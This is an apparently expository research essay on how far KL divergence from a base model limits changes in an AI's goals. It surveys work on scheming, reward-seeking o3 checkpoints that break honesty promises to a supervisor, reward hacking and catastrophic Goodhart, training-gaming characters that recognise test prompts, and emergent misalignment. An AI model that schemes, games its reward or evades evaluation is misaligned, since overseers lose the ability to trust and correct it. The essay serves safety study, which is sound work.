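The best evidence for the second premise comes from research on forgetting. Training a model for a new task often damages its older skills. In *RL's Razor* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested whether reinforcement learning does less damage than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, so any tendency to stay close to the starting model came from the method itself.

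The researchers trained dozens of models each with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then compared those that reached the same accuracy on the new task. They measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old scores as they improved on the new task. The supervised models' scores fell, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

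Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single number that would predict forgetting under either method. Language models were too expensive for a thorough search, so they built a small task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The old skill was recognising items of clothing. They trained about 500 versions with each method and fitted a quadratic curve from each candidate measure to the amount of forgetting:

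| Change measured | Variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖trained) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(trained‖base) on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation distance | 80% |
| Activations | 52–55% |
| Weights | 34–58% |

The same curve fitted both training methods. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variance.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether this correlation was causal. In the digit task, they worked out which perfectly accurate distribution was closest to the starting network and used it to label the supervised training data. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. So the distribution a model ends up with seems to matter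 more than the algorithm used to train it.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in two ways that might explain its smaller divergence. The model trains on its own outputs (on-policy training), and the training usually lowers the probability of bad outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these features on the chemistry questions. Whether or not they used bad outputs, the two on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with a much smaller divergence than the other two.

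The paper's theoretical explanation breaks training into two repeated steps. The first keeps only the model's correct outputs, which gives the closest distribution to the current one that is always correct. The second fits the model to that distribution. Suppose the digit network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 18% and the odd digits 10% in total. Filtering out the odd digits raises each even digit to 20%, a divergence of 0.11 nats. In one of the supervised versions, every even digit had the label 0. A network that learns this perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence on the same picture is 1.7 nats.

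Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the policy with the smallest KL(trained‖base) among the fully accurate policies the model can represent. One condition concerns the geometry of the set of representable policies, and they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet it. Another is that each fitting step is close to exact, with errors that add up to a finite total.

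Ordinary training can break the second condition even in a very simple case. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per reply and gives each reply with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. It starts with 30% on one correct reply, 10% on another and 60% on a wrong one. Reinforcement learning by gradient ascent on the average reward raises each correct reply's score in proportion to how often the model already gives that reply, so the more common one's score rises faster. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, it gives the two correct replies about 95% and 4% of the time. Its divergence from the starting model is then 1.02 nats, which is fairly close to the minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy but still above it. A model that nearly always gave the rarer correct reply would have a divergence of 2.2 nats.

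Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the ways a starting checkpoint shapes the result. Dymetman's toy model, which collapsed onto a few correct texts under a weak penalty, failed similarly. So the second premise is better read as a tendency to favour whatever the model already does often. For characters, that would mean amplifying the most common high-reward character beyond its prior odds.

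### Retained skills are not goals

The forgetting experiments measured which abilities the models kept, but a model could keep all its old skills and still acquire a new goal. None of the six benchmarks tested a model's goals or whether it would cheat if it could do so without being caught. TruthfulQA came closest to testing character. It checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a dishonest character that knew the right answers could do well on it.

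The starting model was also already an assistant. A base model contains a much wider range of characters, so the results don't show which of those training would select.

Later work also puts conditions on the link between divergence and forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual KL penalty covers only prompts from the current task, so it can prevent forgetting only if those prompts are similar enough to the old ones. The paper proves a bound on forgetting that uses divergence measured on the old task. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two parts of a mixture. In that model, an objective with the trained distribution as the first argument of the divergence preserves the old behaviour, provided the target distribution explicitly includes it. The characters people worry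 about would differ mostly in situations unlike training, where a small divergence on training prompts offers the least assurance.

If training reliably found one nearest character, repeated runs from the same model should produce similar characters. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong describes the results as somewhat different in every run. One model wrote like a party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another praised its own answers as complete and worth full marks.

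The untrained model already gave itself a 9 in most of the cases where it named a single number, so a character very close to it would have earned high reward, but the runs still moved away. This is a loose test, because the reward changed along with the model, and Zhong calls it a toy project. The runs might have varied less with a fixed reward. Still, the result suggests that chance can play a large part in the outcome when many characters earn the highest reward.

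### The nearest max-reward goal

Joe Carlsmith uses the idea of nearness to reach a more worrying conclusion in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument concerns a model that has picked up some goal early in training, one that earns a decent reward but not the maximum. At some point the model comes to understand that it is in training, and the rest of the argument goes as follows:

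1. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, keeps changing the model's goal towards one that earns the maximum reward.
2. A great many long-term goals would now earn it. Whatever the model wants in the long run, it has a reason to score well, since a low score might lead the developers to change it.
3. Because these goals are so common, one of them probably lies near the goal the model already has.
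4. The goal that developers intended may be further away, so training produces a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't regard the argument as decisive. In gradient descent, each small step has to improve the reward, and the steps towards full scheming, such as a slightly more long-term goal, may not do so. Some harmless or less harmful goals might also be near. For example, a model that already has a clear concept of reward may need only a small change to want reward for its own sake. Taking all the arguments together, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that developers train with ordinary methods on long, varied tasks. Carlsmith also thinks that if the path of training matters enough, a schemer-like goal that arises early could become permanent, even if gradient descent would otherwise favour another kind of model.

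Carlsmith counts two goals as near each other if gradient descent can easily turn one into the other. KL divergence compares what two models write, so it can rank the same candidate characters differently. Suppose a model flatters people because it wants their approval, and training punishes flattery. The model could come to care about honesty, or it could keep wanting approval and learn that this audience approves of honest answers. Both versions might write the same text in training and therefore have the same divergence from the starting model. The second keeps the original goal, so it is much nearer on Carlsmith's measure. Conversely, teaching a model to answer in Finnish would produce a very large divergence without changing its goal.

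The number of possible scheming goals also matters differently under the two measures. Suppose a base model contains a million training-gaming characters, each with a prior weight of one in a billion. Selecting a particular one could take a KL divergence of up to 20.7 nats. Selecting the whole group, in its original proportions, takes at most 6.9 nats, because the weights add up to one in a thousand. An aligned character with a weight of one in a hundred would still be closer, at 4.6 nats or less. For Carlsmith, a large number of goals matters because it makes it likely that one is nearby. If the base model is treated as a mixture of characters, the number matters only through its effect on the group's total prior weight.

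So someone who accepts the second premise can reach either conclusion, depending on what they mean by nearness. If they mean little change to the goal, training may well favour a schemer. If they mean a small KL divergence on the training text, a schemer and an aligned character that write the same text are equally near, and which one training favours depends on their prior odds.

### Small updates and unsurprising actions

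Limits on how fast a model changes are also a reason for optimism, according to an argument from an AI safety forum. The argument starts with a thought experiment about a device that makes any outcome you specify more likely. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing up the building. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions like this, but language models seem to do so less often.

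The proposed explanation is how reinforcement learning algorithms developed. Trust region policy optimisation, from 2015, kept each update within a set KL divergence of the current policy. PPO, two years later, got a similar effect by clipping the change in probabilities. Methods like these make actions the model has tried somewhat more likely if they did better than expected. A model trained this way to get its owner's mother out of a building would carry her out through the front door. It wouldn't blow up the building, however high the expected reward, unless similar actions had worked for it before.

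The argument's author had the reservation that these methods limit changes in the distribution over actions, while we want small changes in the distribution over outcomes. A small change in actions can have a large effect. For example, changing one digit in a bank transfer barely changes what a model writes but can greatly change the outcome. The author also stressed that making surprising behaviour less likely doesn't make it impossible. Another participant thought that the KL term mostly works sentence by sentence, keeping the text fluent, and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could still exploit a flaw in its reward and explain fluently and at length why that was the natural thing to do.

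Another weakness is that a limit on each update is measured from the current policy, which itself moves, so thousands of small updates can take a model a long way. The argument is therefore most convincing against sudden leaps to a strategy the model has never tried, and weaker against a habit that grows a little with every update.

### Later checkpoints side more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a habit of this kind. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores its outputs. Ordinary tests can't detect this if the grader rewards what the developers want, so the team changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership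 wanted the opposite, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped.

Setting the two against each other was important because, in earlier trials with documents about a single authority, models assumed that the others would agree with it. A model trying to please its users would therefore also do what the grader was said to like. To check the improved method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

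They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
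|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The model also sided more with the grader on questions of coding style as training continued, averaged over 14 evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to whatever it had read.

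The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

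The o3 result fits poorly with a simple version of the nearest-character account, in which training settles early on the closest character that earns a good reward. If that had happened, more training should have left the model's motives mostly unchanged. The result is compatible with a more flexible version, in which the reward that counts as high rises during training and the nearest character that still earns it may be one that pays closer attention to the grader. In that version, though, the rising standard, not nearness, explains most of the change. Testing it would require estimating how likely the starting model was to produce each kind of character and how much reward each could earn.

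The measurement also can't distinguish a training-gaming character, which seeks reward to protect another goal, from one that seeks reward for its own sake.

### What makes a trait spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework does not use the idea of a nearest character. The paper tests it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

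*Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, explains the reasoning with a toy model. Each response either involves reasoning about the reward or doesn't. The model resembles replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads when it reproduces faster than its rivals. In the simplest form of those dynamics, if responses with a trait earn g more reward on average than those without, the trait's odds after training for time t are

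$$\text{odds}(t)=\text{odds}(0)\times e^{g\,t}.$$

This is the tilting formula again, with t in place of 1/β. A trait that starts at odds of 1 to 10,000 reaches even odds when g × t is 9.2. A rarer trait takes longer, but it will still reach even odds if its advantage lasts and training runs long enough.

The post adds that both kinds of reasoning can improve with practice, and that practice in one environment can help in others. If a fixed amount of training is spread over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets a tenth of the practice, while thinking about what the grader wants may get practice in all ten. In the simulations, more environments could offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. This depends on reward-seeking having an advantage to begin with and carrying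 over to other environments at least as well as the narrower skills do. Either condition may be false in a real training run.

On this account, training settles on the nearest character only if no other character earns more reward, or if training stops before one that does becomes as likely. This is consistent with the Bayesian formula but not with any rule that picks the nearest candidate regardless of small differences in reward.

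Simplicity might also affect which character training settles on. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* regards reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about means and ends. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves a related result about how a policy's complexity affects selection, and predicts that training should move from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well. An agent in a small grid world did so in sudden stages. Simple goals can be rarer in pretraining text than complicated ones, so ranking characters by simplicity needn't give the same order as ranking them by KL divergence.

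Distance from the starting model still affects which ways of thinking the model tries during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that the reward can only evaluate the motivations that the model explores. The language-model training runs in *RL's Razor* sampled 512 responses per batch. At that batch size, a way of thinking that appears in one response in 10,000 would turn up about once every 20 batches, often enough for a reward to strengthen it. One that appears in one response in a billion would turn up about once every two million batches, so training would almost certainly end before it appeared.

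## Why KL divergence can mislead about goals

A small KL divergence does rule some changes out. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much the probability of any event A can differ between two distributions:

$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

If a fine-tuned model diverges from its base by 0.02 nats on some prompt, the probability that its response has any given property, such as containing a lie or deleting a file, differs from the base model's by at most 0.1. If a coin toss decides which of the two models answers, a reader who sees the answer will correctly guess which model wrote it at most 55% of the time.

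The guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence grows. At 2 nats or more it sets no limit, because it allows a change of 1 or more. The divergence also has to cover the whole response, and at 0.02 nats per token, a 500-token response reaches 10 nats. When the figure is an average over prompts, the inequality limits only the average change, and behavior on individual prompts can change much more.

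For events that the base model almost never produces, another limit holds at higher divergences. If an event has probability q under the base model and p under the fine-tuned one, then

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

This bound comes from grouping all responses by whether the event happens. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so the divergence between the two-outcome distributions is at most the original one. The base model might give a particular string of 200 random tokens a probability of e^−2,000. Under a limit of 20 nats, the fine-tuned model can write that string at most about 1% of the time. Fluent but dishonest replies are far more likely under the base model. If it gives them one time in a million, the fine-tuned model can be dishonest every time with a divergence of only ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, which is within the same limit.

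This supports the intuition in a comment on the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* that the KL penalty constrains a model's sentences more than its plans. The base model is astronomically unlikely to produce a particular string of gibberish, but it may occasionally produce a plan to cheat, written in good English.

### Four constructions

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of some harmful action, such as sending a user's password to a stranger, from one in a million to 1%. The divergence is

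$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}=0.092-0.010=0.082\ \text{nats}.$$

KL divergence depends only on probabilities and takes no account of how much an action matters. Suppose that, in a million conversations where a particular action is possible, the base model would take it about once and the fine-tuned model about 10,000 times. That is a divergence of 0.082 nats, the same as for a model that used to open half its replies with "Certainly" and now opens 70% of them that way.

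Gao and colleagues briefly mentioned this kind of tiny, targeted change but did not test it. The arithmetic shows that such changes are possible, but not that training tends to make them.

Averaging over prompts can hide even an extreme change in character. If a fine-tuned model diverges from the base model by 50 nats on one prompt in 100,000, and not at all on the rest, the average divergence is only 0.0005 nats. A researcher who measures it on 10,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing every prompt on which the models differ. If the sample includes one, it raises the average by 0.005 nats, which would be easy to mistake for noise.

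Two characters with different motives can also write the same text on every measured prompt, as the aligned and training-gaming characters did earlier, which makes the divergence between them zero. Real networks never match exactly, but a small divergence would be hard to interpret, because Kishino and colleagues measured about 80 nats per text between models that differed only in their random seeds.

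Large divergences can be just as misleading, because they can arise without a new goal. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer in a language that the base model writes poorly, and the new answers diverge by 0.5 nats per token. A 600-token answer then diverges by 300 nats. Extra length can have a similar effect. If the base model would stop with a probability of 20% after every sentence and the fine-tuned model always continues, each sentence adds 0.22 nats, and a chain of reasoning with 1,000 sentences adds 223 nats. A real base model would probably become less likely to stop as the text grew longer, which would lower the total.

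### Where the divergence falls in a response

In *Sparse but Critical* (ICLR 2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba measured how training changes a model's predictions token by token. They studied the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. One was trained with DAPO, which had no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which constrained the model more. Each trained version wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. The team then ran the base model over the same solutions and compared its predictions with the trained version's at every token.

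Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two predictions by averaging each one's KL divergence from their midpoint. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and never exceeds about 0.69 nats.

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. It tended to be highest near the start of a solution and rose slightly again at the end. Where the predictions differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the base model's three most likely. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce such sparse changes.

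To find out whether the few changed positions mattered, the team swapped tokens. In one experiment the base model wrote the solution, but the trained model supplied the token wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the trained model wrote and the base model supplied those tokens. The AIME 2024 results were:

| Training method | Main writer | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before swapping | Accuracy after swapping |
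|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 (5%) | 26% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 8.5% |

Replacing 29 tokens undid all the gains from SimpleRL training on these problems. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They generated solutions with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. The solutions grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the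 trained model's. The base model continues from each substituted token, so a few substitutions can change everything that follows.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model begin with that word, with no other help, its accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase of about a third of the full gain. Forcing the opening only conditions the base model on that word, so if the base model would have opened that way one time in 1,000, the divergence is 6.9 nats, or about 0.002 nats per token over a 3,000-token solution.

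These experiments measured mathematical skill, and a change of goals might be spread across tokens differently. But the choice to report a mistake or hide it may also depend on only a few tokens, which would barely change the average divergence over a long response.

### What researchers find at the points of highest divergence

If most of the divergence is in a few places, researchers could look there to find out what changed. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Model diffing is the search for systematic differences in behaviour between two models without deciding in advance what to look for.

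Their KL-based method has four steps:

1. One model answers a set of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Both models score every token of the answers. At each position, the researchers divide the KL divergence by the sum of the two models' entropies, a measure of how uncertain each one is. This favours places where both models are confident and disagree.
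3. At the positions with the highest scores, each model writes 20 short continuations.
4. Another language model reads the continuations and proposes descriptions of the difference.

The published examples compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. At one high-scoring position, all 20 continuations from one version opened a formula with two dollar signs, and all 20 from the other used one. At another, one version marked its headings with hash signs while the other put them in bold. Most of the differences were in formatting or minor variations in wording, and the method found nothing more interesting.

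This is suggestive but a weak test of whether KL divergence can find a change of character, because two versions of the same commercial assistant may have had much the same character. The paper's other methods, which compare whole responses, also found mainly differences in style and formatting. For example, tables appeared in 0.7% of one version's responses and 13.9% of the other's. Dividing by the entropies also favours fixed conventions in the search. A model nearly always formats its headings the same way, but it can phrase a piece of bad advice in many ways, so it will be less certain of each token.

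Comparing whole responses did reveal a change of character in another pair of models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the same model after training on risky financial advice. A language model summarising the differences between their answers described the fine-tuned model's advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful. On new prompts, that description applied to only 3.4% of the pairs of answers, but it correctly identified the fine-tuned model in every one of those pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496, and this difference appeared in far more of the pairs. A divergence averaged over all the prompts would combine the two changes in one number.

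### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Developers use KL penalties partly to limit the damage from a faulty reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine when this works. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They treat the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. Their probability falls at least as fast as some exponential curve in a light-tailed distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

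If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy earns at least that reward within that divergence. To construct it, choose a very high reward t, and make responses that score above t come up with probability c/t. Their contribution to the average is at least c. Write q for the base model's probability of scoring above t. The KL divergence is then roughly

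$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{t\,q}.$$

With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t increases. The table uses c = 10 and compares two base models. The first scores above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail), and the second does so with probability e^−t (a light tail).

| t | Responses above t after training | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
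|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the model has changed about one response in 100,000, and its average measured reward has risen by more than 10. But if the extreme scores come from errors, the true value of its responses is about the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

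Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided that the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit. But they think independence fails in practice, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with values between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, and selecting for them leaves the average true value at zero.

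Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha looked roughly normal, although its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The highest-scoring token sequence they found in a search scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and Llama's probability of writing it was about e^−1,340. Using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by about 0.02.

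The theorem shows that policies with a tiny divergence and a huge reward exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. The theorem also doesn't apply when a program marks answers right or wrong, because that reward is bounded and a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence,

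$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\sum_y P(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, and a higher α gives more weight to responses that have become much more likely. With α = 2, the heavy-tailed policies in the table have divergences of 9.2, 13.8 and 18.4 nats, so the penalty now rises as the exploit becomes more extreme. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, though not for ones as heavy as 1/t³. In their experiments, higher values of α kept the training reward closer to a stronger reward model's scores. But they had to create the heavy tails artificially, for example by raising the rewards to powers as high as ten, because common reward models appear light-tailed on familiar prompts.

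*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that the usual penalty compares the actions two policies choose, but similar actions can lead to very different situations. The paper instead compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. It uses chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to Rényi divergence with α = 2. If the measured reward correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches, maximising the measured reward minus this penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. This penalty worked better than penalising differences in actions in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

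A better reward can also make a large divergence harmless. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar responses. A policy trained on it without a KL penalty moved far from its reference model and still performed well. Training without the penalty on an ordinary reward model also led to a large divergence, but that policy performed badly.

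### What an imitator can't rule out

Developers can also use a KL penalty to try to stop the assistant from doing things that trustworthy people would never do. But the penalty measures distance from a model that imitates people, not from the people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how much this can matter. Suppose some trusted people never take a certain action, but a base model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 0.5% because the training data doesn't rule it out. The people's divergence from the base model is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the standard used in pretraining. A fine-tuned model that also takes the action 0.5% of the time can have zero divergence from the base model, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

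Their main theorem assumes an ideal imitator that predicts by Solomonoff induction. This is a mixture of all computable predictors, in which each one's prior weight halves with every extra bit in its program. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program in the mixture that predicts the trusted people well.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then does whatever earns nearly the highest reward.
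3. The variant needs extra code only to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for good actions. If that takes 300 bits, its prior weight is 2^−300 times the original's.
4. Data collected before the event can't change this ratio, because the two programs have predicted the same things.
5. After the event, an agent can therefore switch to maximising reward with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 300 bits, or 208 nats.

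This is the log(1/w) bound for selecting one character from a mixture, where w is the character's weight and the character is a reward-maximiser. The figure of 300 bits is only illustrative, but the total KL divergence doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life. Over a million tokens, 300 bits (208 nats) would average about 0.0002 nats per token. The result doesn't depend on how well the trusted people behaved. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

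The theorem is cause for concern only if the agent can find a strategy that earns nearly the highest reward and such strategies are harmful. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network may give strange behaviour much more or much less weight than an ideal imitator would.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the reward was how positive the student sounded. A specially designed network limited the agent's total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation, an average of at most 0.08 nats per token.

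With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model assigned such high probability to more silence that continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, divergence per token was lower, but silence was at least as common. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

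The experiment confirms that an agent can switch to a strange pattern and then continue it while adding very little KL divergence beyond that of the switch itself. It didn't test the claim that behaviour which nearly maximises reward tends to be simple. Silence is also an unremarkable failure, and nothing suggests that the agent had acquired a goal beyond its reward.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it, and asks a person for help when those models disagree. If the true model of the trusted people is among the plausible ones, an agent kept within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to a limit on total variation distance, which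 would allow an agent to take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the trusted policy never took it.

### Measuring on chosen prompts

Many of these problems are worst when researchers average over ordinary prompts, but they can choose other prompts. The character in the earlier example differs by 50 nats on one prompt in 100,000. If one prompt in ten in the test set is of that kind, the average rises 10,000-fold, to 5 nats. Suitable prompts might give a model the chance to cheat unobserved, tell it that it is about to be shut down, or put it in charge of someone's money. It also helps to report the divergence for each kind of prompt, along with the most extreme cases.

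Kempf and colleagues give an example of how much the prompts matter. They took a version of Google's Gemma 2 that earlier researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The assumption was apparent when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. None of the methods they tried detected it from 1,000 WildChat prompts, and only 57 of those prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 responses to each of the 57 from the trained model and from the original. Fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. KL divergence measured on the same prompts would have reflected the trained model's shorter answers, but probably little of the assumption.

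On the right prompts, comparing probabilities can reveal more than reading responses. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of a particular harmful reply from one in a million to one in 10,000. A thousand sampled responses will probably not include that reply, but a researcher who calculates its probability under both models will find that it has become 100 times as likely. The log-ratio for that reply is 4.6 nats, but it adds only about 0.0004 nats to the KL divergence, so it helps to examine individual replies as well as the average. However, a harmful reply can take many forms, and the researcher has to guess at least some of them.

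Measuring in both directions helps too. Suppose a base model admits to a mistake in 5% of its answers to some prompt, and the fine-tuned model never does. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model is only 0.05 nats, but the base model's divergence from the fine-tuned model is infinite. The first direction, which is the usual one, gives little weight to good habits that a model has lost, particularly if they were uncommon.

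Even with better prompts, KL divergence doesn't show what changed or whether the change is an improvement. A base model might continue a request for a poison recipe with the recipe, so an assistant that reliably refuses should have a large divergence on that prompt. On a prompt about shutdown, a large divergence could come from a new willingness to resist or from more frequent use of bullet points, and someone has to read the responses to find out which.

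Carefully chosen prompts also don't help when a character that is gaming its training recognises them as tests, and questions about shutdown or unguarded money are among the easiest to recognise.

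## Experiments in which a model's character changed

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked about things unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and it makes a good test for KL divergence because training on a narrow kind of text changed the model's character broadly.

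Nadaf (2026) stresses in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A second language model rated each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish.

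### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues also trained on nearly identical code, but changed the requests to ask for flawed code for a security course. The broad misalignment mostly disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment either, and that the effect of insecure code was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

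The two models learned to write almost the same replies but ended up with different characters, so similar text doesn't imply a similar character. Under the persona selection model, the same code suggests a careless or malicious author in one case and a teacher in the other.

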